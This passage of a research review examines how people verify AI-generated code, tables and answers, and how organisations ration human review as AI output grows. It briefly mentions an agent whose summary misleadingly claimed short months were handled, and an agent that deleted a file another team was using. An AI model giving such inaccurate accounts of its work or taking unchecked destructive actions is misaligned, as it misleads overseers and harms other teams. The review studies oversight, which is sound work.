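| Abbreviation | CMF | Empty |

William Smith has no middle name, so when the code joins his initials, the missing middle initial makes the whole result missing. Kim can now ask for code that skips an absent middle name.

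To form the groups, ColDeco labels the values in each row, including the intermediate results. The labels record whether a value is missing, blank, true or positive, or belongs to a column with no more than three different text values. Rows with the same set of labels go into the same group. This would reveal two blank results in a table of 10,000 rows, but not the wrong average for the shop that opened in September. That shop's average of £6,667 is positive, like all the others, so ColDeco would group it with the correct rows.

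In a test of the tool, 24 people each judged four generated columns, with seven minutes per column. They were right in 43 of 48 attempts when the column was correct, but in only 20 of 48 when it was faulty. The faulty columns came from harder tasks, and people ran out of time in 16 of the attempts to judge them.

Participants had helper columns for only half of their tasks, and the columns did not significantly improve their judgements. One faulty column was supposed to mark popular or highly rated television shows. Only 2 of the 12 people with helper columns judged it correctly, compared with 7 of the 12 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the fault came at the end of a chain of conditions, and people had to expand the calculation four times to reach the relevant values. Participants still rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Everyone had the descriptions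 and row groups, so the study can't show whether those features helped.

### Live previews of generated code

A programmer can check code by running it, but adding commands to print the intermediate results takes time. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor called LEAP that displays these results automatically. The programmer asks for code, gets five suggestions and previews one. Boxes beside the code show the values at each line and update whenever the programmer edits the code.

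In their example, a biologist wants the most common pair of letters in a strand of DNA. If two pairs are equally common, the program should return the one that comes first in the alphabet. One suggestion looks right, but the boxes show two pairs with the same count, and the code returns the last one. Another suggestion crashes as soon as she previews it. She goes back to the first and tries several ways of sorting the tied pairs until the boxes show the right answer.

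Seventeen people, mostly students, tried this task and another that involved a table of data about dogs. Eight had the live values, and nine had to run the code themselves. All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without live values. In three cases, people accepted code that mishandled the tie, and in the other three, they ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked.

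On either task alone, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each). Over both tasks, five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.03), but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. The live values also reduced mental effort on the dog data task but not on the DNA task, where people spent much of their effort fixing the code.

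One participant who missed the tie had relied on the code's comments, one of which wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. The billing agent's summary, "monthly billing, with short months handled", was misleading in the same way.

Live values reveal a fault only if the chosen input triggers it. The DNA test happened to contain a tie, but a customer who joined in the middle of a month would not have exposed the billing fault. A copilot could suggest more revealing inputs, but its suggestions might miss the same cases as its code.

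### When links to sources help

A link to the right passage can save a reviewer from searching a whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared this kind of help with AI explanations. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

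One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw an explanation from an AI model prompted to justify the answer.

| What people saw | Average time for a correct judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% |
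| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. People with AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but overall accuracy obscures this because they also accepted nearly all the correct ones. They were just as confident as the other groups. The paragraphs saved over a quarter of the time, with no sign that people missed more mistakes.

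Short passages worked less well for answers that summarised or combined several points. On these, people with the full article were more accurate than those with AI explanations. They also did slightly better than those with the three paragraphs, although that difference could be due to chance. A short passage may leave out something the reviewer needs.

A citation helps most when it leads to a short passage from a trusted source that settles the question. A passage that is about the right subject but does not support the claim may falsely reassure the reader. The physicians who used CORA, for example, often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. A copilot can make this less likely by opening the source at the exact passage, with enough surrounding text to show exceptions and conditions.

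Citations also can't show what the draft has left out. The lease summary could have linked every claim to the right clause and still not mentioned the rent increase. Links back to the user's request could help. In nl2spec, a phrase in the requirement with no matching part in the formula would suggest that the model had left it out. But this works only for what the user wrote down, and the manager had not asked about rent increases.

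### Highlighting likely errors

Reviewers could save time if the copilot marked the passages most likely to be wrong. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The simplest way to mark doubtful passages is to highlight low-probability tokens.

However, a low probability often doesn't indicate a mistake. There may be dozens of good names for a new variable, so each one has a low probability even though none is wrong. The model can also give a high probability to a mistake.

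Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tried highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to edit. They first had nine people correct code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, with six working on each piece. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Thirty other programmers each did one task with these highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with no highlights.

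| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, although both methods marked about the same amount of text. The probability-based highlights had no clear benefit over code without highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

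The edit-based highlights drew on other people's corrections of exactly the same code, which a real copilot would not have. A company could train a model on records of past edits, but its predictions for new code would be less accurate. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what such highlights can do.

Even good highlights can draw attention away from other faults. In one task, a program meant to convert numbers to base 7 added an extra zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program would still fail in one unusual case that the tests did not cover.

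Probabilities may be more useful when a single fact is in doubt. A number in a factual answer usually has one correct value, so a low probability is more likely to mean that the number is unreliable. Gordon and colleagues cite a study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which coloured measurements in search results helped people spot incorrect information faster.

In a newer test, however, confidence marks did not make people more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw none of these.

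People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no scores. Their agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Those who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate, perhaps partly because the AI was often confident when it was wrong.

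The wording of a warning can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while impersonal statements of uncertainty had less effect. A copilot that hedged every answer would lose this benefit, because the warning would no longer distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones.

### Making users stop and think

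A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. CORA, for example, made physicians answer each question before they saw its advice. Another design gives evidence for and against several options without recommending any. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that such features can make people more accurate, but they also slow people down, take more effort or leave people less satisfied.

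Users who become more sceptical may also reject more good drafts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, among others, and concludes that forcing functions reduce over-reliance but do not improve appropriate reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones).

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that a forcing function makes a team reject 5 more bad drafts and 15 more good ones, and that redoing any draft takes an hour. If each bad draft would waste ten hours if accepted, the team saves 50 hours and spends 20 redoing drafts, for a net gain of 30 hours. If each would waste only one hour, the team has a net loss of 15 hours.

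The time the feature takes also counts. With Lijo's figures of 600 minutes for an escaped mistake and 10 minutes for a repair, an extra minute on every draft is worthwhile if it catches at least one more mistake per 590 drafts. The feature would easily meet that threshold for contracts or prescriptions, but not for many emails.

A specific question, like the one about hidden assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested, may take less effort to answer than a general demand to think harder. A spreadsheet copilot could display an assumption it has made, such as "every shop traded for 12 months", for the manager to confirm. This might have reminded the manager about September, whereas a standing notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't show where to look.

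### The dispute over explanations

Copilots can usually explain their answers, but the explanations may not help people judge them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI explanations in the test by Irons and colleagues had the same effect.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI's answer is that a maze has a way through, which a person could spend a long time searching for. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the AI found the route or whether the AI is usually reliable.

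Many explanations describe what influenced the AI without giving the user a way to check the result. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me". The reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible, so the user has to read the rest to check the classification. By contrast, if the AI answers a question about where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence giving his birthplace, the user can check the answer from that sentence alone, provided the source is reliable.

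The same explanation can be enough for one question and useless for another. A route through the maze proves that a way out exists, but not that the route is the shortest. A bad route doesn't prove that there is no way out. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the AI to help only if it draws the shortest route to each.

If people can verify answers easily, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. The person accepts every correct answer from the AI and solves the remaining problems alone. Their combined accuracy is:

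a + (1 − a) × h

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%. If the person accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest alone, together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82% of the time. If the person could not tell which answers were right, they would do better to ignore this AI. The formula assumes perfect checking and leaves out the time that checking takes.

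As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would be to classify the explanations before the experiment.

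One objection is that an explanation should be faithful, meaning it should accurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld reply that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the route through the maze is valid, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it another way. They accept that faithful explanations can help with other work, such as finding faults in a model or learning over time what it does well.

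*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which people checking an AI's verdicts on factual claims did not over-rely on the AI more with explanations than without them. This newer evidence challenges the view that explanations generally increase over-reliance. Many participants used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

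This result is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because participants could compare the explanation with evidence. In the test by Irons and colleagues, those who saw the AI explanation could not open the article. The studies also differed in other ways, so access to evidence may not fully explain the different results. But a designer has little to lose by putting the evidence next to the explanation.

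Other proposals change what the explanation says or when it appears. Irons and colleagues suggest giving the case for and against an answer, which has reduced over-reliance in other research but not eliminated it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) starts from the idea that explaining why the AI is uncertain should be more useful than defending its answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supportive explanations only when users' trust is low, so that they don't dismiss good advice.

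### Meta's trial of suggested fixes

Every extra feature gives the reviewer something else to look at. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at Meta in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. When a reviewer asked for a change to a colleague's code, an AI model wrote a patch, a small piece of code that makes the change, to help the colleague respond faster.

In a randomised trial in late 2024, both the reviewer and the author could see the patches. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each proposed change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. For a ten-minute review, 6.7% is 40 seconds, or about 110 hours over 10,000 reviews. Reviewers said they felt obliged to check the patches before approving a change.

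Meta withdrew the feature and tried a new version. Authors still saw the patches, but reviewers had to click to open them. In a second trial, review times no longer differed significantly from those without AI. Authors accepted patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% in the first trial.

Both trials used GPT-4o, so the acceptance rates are out of date. The effect on reviewers could persist with better models, because correct patches also take time to read. Maddila and colleagues did not report how many faulty patches got through in each trial. Collapsing the patches saved reviewers time and left the checking to the code authors, but it may also have removed a useful second check. A company that copies the design should track the defects that get past review as well as the time reviewers spend.

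### Plans, permissions and results from agents

Most of these experiments tested short answers or single pieces of code. An agent produces a plan, perhaps dozens of actions, and a finished result, so there is much more to check. The findings offer some guidance on how to present this work, but designers would need to test each design with people doing real tasks.

An agent's plan is quick to read, and rejecting a bad one prevents a wasted run. Suppose an agent misreads one request in five, checking the plan takes 2 minutes and catches half of the misreadings, and reviewing a misdirected result wastes 30 minutes. The check then saves an average of 3 minutes (0.2 × 0.5 × 30), slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes. It is more valuable if the agent's actions are hard to undo.

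Reviewers still need to check the result after approving a plan, because an agent can carry out a sound plan badly, as in the billing example. Adding more detail to the plan may not help much. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which seeing an AI's multi-step workflow made people more critical but increased their mental load, and the people and AI did no better together. A short plan that states the agent's assumptions and what it will leave unchanged would probably be easier to judge than a list of every step.

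Requests for permission can interrupt the user too often. The agent in Gradle's comparison made 39 command-line calls. If the user had spent 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals would have taken 13 minutes. Nearly all such requests are harmless, so many users would probably start approving them without reading them.

An agent could instead work freely on a separate copy of the project and ask only before actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people, such as deleting shared files, sending a message or charging a customer. Its request has to give the reviewer enough information to decide. In Gray Swan's scenario, where an agent deleted a program file that another team was using, asking "Delete this file?" would not have been enough. The agent would also have needed to say which teams had used the file recently.

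After a long run, the user needs a summary, but one written by the agent can be as misleading as the comment about ties in the LEAP study. Software can record some of the facts directly, including which files changed, which commands failed, and which tests the agent added, altered or deleted. The agent can then explain its choices and link each claim to the relevant change or result. For Epoch's experiment on AI models, the top of the record could have shown the share of runs that returned no answer (22%) and a few of the failed runs.

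People may not check an agent's work even when they can see it take shape. *TableTalk* (2025) reports that participants using a spreadsheet agent did little testing or debugging, and that evaluators later found errors in the formulas. The same happened with the comparison tool. One participant kept telling the agent not to display "excellent" for scores below 100 but never looked at the formula. The paper recommends that agents explain each formula in detail as they add it. Given the evidence on explanations, the agent should probably also show the results for a score of 100 and one just below it, so that the user can check them at a glance.

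Splitting a large change into smaller ones can also make checking easier, if the reviewer can test each part separately. For the billing change, the agent could first submit the rule for calculating dates, with a table of payments for customers who joined on the 15th, 30th and 31st. Once the developer approved the rule, the agent could connect it to the payment system. The developer would see the wrong March date in the table before the code could charge anyone.

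Too many small parts would confuse the developer, just as ColDeco's helper columns confused some users as they multiplied. Parts that work on their own can also fail when combined, for example if the date rule uses London time and the payment system uses New York time, so the developer still has to run the whole program before releasing it.

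## Organising review when output exceeds reviewers' capacity

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

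Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The company reached its target after ten months. It had unusually good conditions, including no limit on AI spending, so most companies would probably see a smaller rise.

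### What happened to review

More people were also submitting code, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
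| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By a rough calculation, the company now handles 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. People write comments on about 65 of those, up from 39, so they are doing more reviewing. But about 99 get no human review, up from 11. Throughout the period, people approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment. They may have read some of these carefully, but there is no way to tell from the records.

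Careful review also got slower. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, and at least 114 hours when delays were worst. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

The decline in human review isn't universal, since Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend among agents' merged pull requests in public projects.

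### What flat revert rates can show

After the surge, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes in the same project than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

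The fall in the share of pull requests reverted is weaker evidence that review still catches what it used to. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. The billing fault would have been noticed only when a customer who joined on 31 January paid too early in March. A developer would then probably have corrected the date rule and kept the rest of the change, so the records would show no revert. He and colleagues also had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain. And although reverts fell as a share of pull requests, each developer still made about 1.4 times as many.

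Studies of open-source code suggest that some of the work of correcting AI output comes later. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted changes by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than human ones. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI was not much less stable at first but needed more follow-up changes over time. A small part of the code accounted for most of this extra work.

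Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A review backlog could explain part of that gap, but so could unneeded code.

### What reviewers say has changed

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company, and on a later survey of the company's developers. In July and August 2026, 2,590 developers answered the survey, about 9% of those invited.

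Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focus more on high-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. AI makes this possible by fixing small faults before a person looks at the code. But some reviewers had little choice about the shift, because they no longer had time to read every line. Respondents also said they spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem (56%).

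The added burden came from several directions:

- 60% met oversized pull requests more often than before AI, and 13% less often.
- 49% more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% less often.
- 42% more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13% less often.
- 47% more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% less often.

One interviewee described trying to coach an agent through a change's author, who simply passed the review comments on to it. The agent never got the change right, and the reviewer lost the time that the author had saved. However, 47% of respondents said that descriptions without the necessary context had become less common, compared with 20% who said they had become more common.

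Using AI to review did not seem to solve the volume problem. Most respondents (82%) had used it, and most who assessed its effects thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, and people who saw more AI comments reported no less. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI because they are already overloaded, so the survey can't show that AI review fails to help. It does suggest that buying an AI reviewer won't be enough to clear a review backlog, partly because someone has to verify its comments.

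### Which remedies reviewers favour

Newman and colleagues asked which of the remedies people had used, or seen others use, helped most. Each respondent could pick two.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors give more context on their intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
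| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The project blocks oversized pull requests | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

A remedy that few people have experienced scores low in the last column even if it works well. Among people who had experienced size limits, about 60% picked them, close to the two thirds who picked self-review. Only about a third of those who had experienced extra people or hours picked that remedy. These figures reflect opinions, and the study didn't measure whether any remedy reduced escaped defects or waiting times.

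### How maintainers protect their time

Open-source maintainers are more exposed to overload, because in many projects anyone can submit code and may never return to fix it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, recruiting them partly through open-source projects. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 60.7%, including 25.9% who called them a major one.

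Many respondents now decide whether a pull request deserves a review before they read it closely. For AI-written ones, 66.5% want the tests to pass first, and 41.8% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If an AI-written description is vague or generic, 64.9% postpone or skip the review. This triage is quick for the maintainer and returns the work of explaining the change to the submitter.

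Maintainers generally give newcomers a chance. If a submission looked like a one-off written by AI, 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change, while only 12.6% would close it for looking like unedited AI output. A professional response to initial feedback strongly influenced 82.4% of maintainers, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Contributors who didn't understand the code would find it hard to answer questions about it well, even if they had used AI to write a fluent description.

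Even so, part of the burden may fall on newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Stricter maintainers could explain the drop, but so could worse submissions.

### Should a person review every change?

One team at StrongDM, a security software company, bars people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People describe what the software should do and the scenarios it must handle, and agents write and test code until it does so. The only other job left to people is correcting the system as a whole.

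People therefore still influence quality through the scenarios. If someone had thought to include a scenario about a customer who joined on 31 January, it would have caught the billing fault. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach upends how people assign responsibility for software.

By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues. The reasons given are security and the need for a person to take responsibility. Many open-source projects have milder rules. Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

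Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the fullest case against mandatory human review. Monperrus argues that agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines of code with subtle errors that a human reviewer is unlikely to spot. Reviewers under pressure then approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass, so review delays the work and provides little assurance. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review most changes, with several different models used to reduce shared blind spots.

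Despite the title, Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for. *Harness Engineering*, an article about building software with agents, similarly argues that a good set-up should direct human input to where it matters most. The practical disagreement with OWASP and Debian is therefore mainly about routine changes.

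The evidence supports Monperrus's criticism of human review better than it supports confidence in AI review. At He and colleagues' company, people approved half of all pull requests without comment even before the surge, and a rule that every change needs a reviewer could be satisfied in the same way. But Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on benchmark scores, which METR's maintainers showed to be a poor guide to whether code is fit to merge. Using several models doesn't ensure that every error is caught, since all 11 systems in Litvak's test missed the same omissions.

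Most companies seem to fall somewhere in between. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 82% said their developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. But 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so their companies would find it hard to focus review on the risky ones.

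### Comparing the options

| Option | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review first | Removes obvious faults before a colleague spends time on them | The author may share the agent's misunderstanding, or treat the step as a formality |
| Size limits | Keep each change short enough to read | Create more pull requests, and can hide faults in how the parts fit together |
| Risk tiers | Save reviewers' time for changes that could do the most harm | A dangerous change may end up in the safe tier |
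| Random sampling | Shows whether unreviewed changes are as safe as the team believes | Leaves faults in all the changes outside the sample |
| Rationed submissions | Keep the queue within reviewers' capacity | Delay or turn away good work |

A team can combine these approaches. Self-review is the easiest to start with, because it needs no new software and the author already knows what the change is for. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors also go through several rounds of AI review before asking a colleague to review the work. The author, rather than the reviewer, then has to deal with the AI's false alarms.

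A team that measures productivity by counting pull requests should be careful with size limits, because splitting a change raises the count.

Limiting submissions makes sense when they take almost no effort to produce. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents suggested a soft limit on how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open at once. Others wanted contributors to discuss a problem with the maintainers before sending any code. This protects against unwanted features, but it also delays newcomers who have a simple, correct fix.

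### Risk tiers at Meta

The largest documented system of risk tiers is RADAR, which Meta built as agents increased its output. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it decides whether a change can skip human review:

1. It excludes some kinds of change altogether, such as those to open-source code or to systems covered by financial reporting law.
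2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For code that people write, only the safest 5% normally qualify. For certain agent tasks with a good record, the safest 50% do.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of change, such as the removal of unused code.
4. Automatic tests and other checks run before the change goes in.

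The system also limits the damage from a mistake in these rules. An agent task must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and Meta caps how many changes each task can merge per day. Agents' changes merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. Some human-written changes merge immediately, and a person reviews them afterwards. This removes the wait but not the reviewer's work, and any faulty code is already in use by the time someone reviews it.

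RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Much of this difference must come from selection, since the system picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. The figures suggest that Meta can identify safe changes, but they don't show what human review would have added. Meta could find out by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

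A risk score also misses some dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes contain six of them and the other 900 contain four. Reviewers will find far more of these changes per hour in the flagged group, but a company that never reviews the rest will let all four through.

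CodeRabbit decides which changes need human review based on the risk of each change and the developer's record. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. If a developer sends out risky changes without asking for a review, their work goes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

### Dividing ten hours of review

Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 60 changes. The figures below are invented, and the harm from a missed mistake is measured in the hours people would spend dealing with it.

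| Risk | Changes | Chance of a serious mistake | Harm if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (payments, access rights) | 5 | 20% | 50 hours |
| Medium (ordinary features) | 15 | 10% | 10 hours |
| Low (wording, unused code) | 40 | 5% | 1 hour |

With no review, the expected harm is 67 hours a week, 50 of them from the five high-risk changes. If, as in Lijo's model, reviewers search steadily and take an average of 20 minutes to find a mistake, they find 39% of mistakes in 10 minutes, 63% in 20 minutes and 95% in an hour.

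| Risk | Equal time: minutes per change | Harm left | Time by risk: minutes per change | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 30.3 hours | 60 | 2.5 hours |
| Medium | 10 | 9.1 hours | 20 | 5.5 hours |
| Low | 10 | 1.2 hours | 0 | 2.0 hours |
| Total | | 40.6 hours | | 10.0 hours |

Both plans use ten hours of review, but allocating the time by risk cuts the remaining harm by three quarters. Leaving the low-risk changes unreviewed adds less than an hour of harm. An eleventh hour of review, spread over the high-risk changes, would save about 1.1 hours, only slightly more than the hour it takes.

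If output doubles but the team still has ten hours for review, the best plan is to spend about 50 minutes on each of the ten high-risk changes and about three minutes on each of the 30 medium-risk ones. The remaining harm rises to roughly 38 hours, most of it from ordinary features that reviewers have barely read. Another hour of review would now prevent about two and a half hours of harm, which is a good reason to add reviewers or limit submissions.

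The plan also depends on putting each change in the right tier. If one of the 40 low-risk changes each week is actually high-risk, it adds ten hours of expected harm, doubling the amount that remained under the original plan. To look for such changes, the team could take half an hour from the medium tier and spend it on three randomly chosen low-risk changes, at ten minutes each. By the same arithmetic, this would add about half an hour of expected harm a week.

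Random sampling finds such errors slowly. A sample of three changes out of 40 would include the misplaced one 7.5% of the time, so with one such error a week, the team would have only a 54% chance of drawing at least one in ten weeks. A fixed rule, such as treating every change to the payment code as high-risk, would immediately cover the risks the team already knows about. Random sampling can reveal risks the team hasn't thought of, and the team can then add rules for them.

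## Keeping reviewers competent and settling who is responsible

Sending the riskiest work to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can judge it and someone is responsible if the approval turns out to be wrong. Copilots put both conditions at risk, because people who leave the work to AI may not learn to do it, and an organisation may want someone to sign off on work they had no real chance to check.

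### Learning with a copilot

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects developers who are learning a new tool. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

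People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with the assistant were not significantly faster, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The quiz covered debugging, code reading and concepts, all of which a reviewer needs, but not code writing. The gap was largest for debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

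The results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
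| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Those who kept asking it to check their code scored lowest, which is discouraging for reviewers who rely on AI in the same way. But these groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have chosen the better approaches.

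In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored higher on a programming task than students without it (89% against 69%) but lower on a quiz about its content (41% against 53%). The gap was still there two days later (39% against 52%), and it came from learning less to begin with rather than forgetting faster. Only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

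### Why the results differ

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI reduced learning and others in which it improved learning. In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students either no AI, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor or a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Compared with no AI, the ordinary tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

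Contractor and Reyes, whom Fan also cites, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they lost access.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some of these people had an assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more readily. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants answered follow-up questions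 without AI, and modest gains for those with less education.

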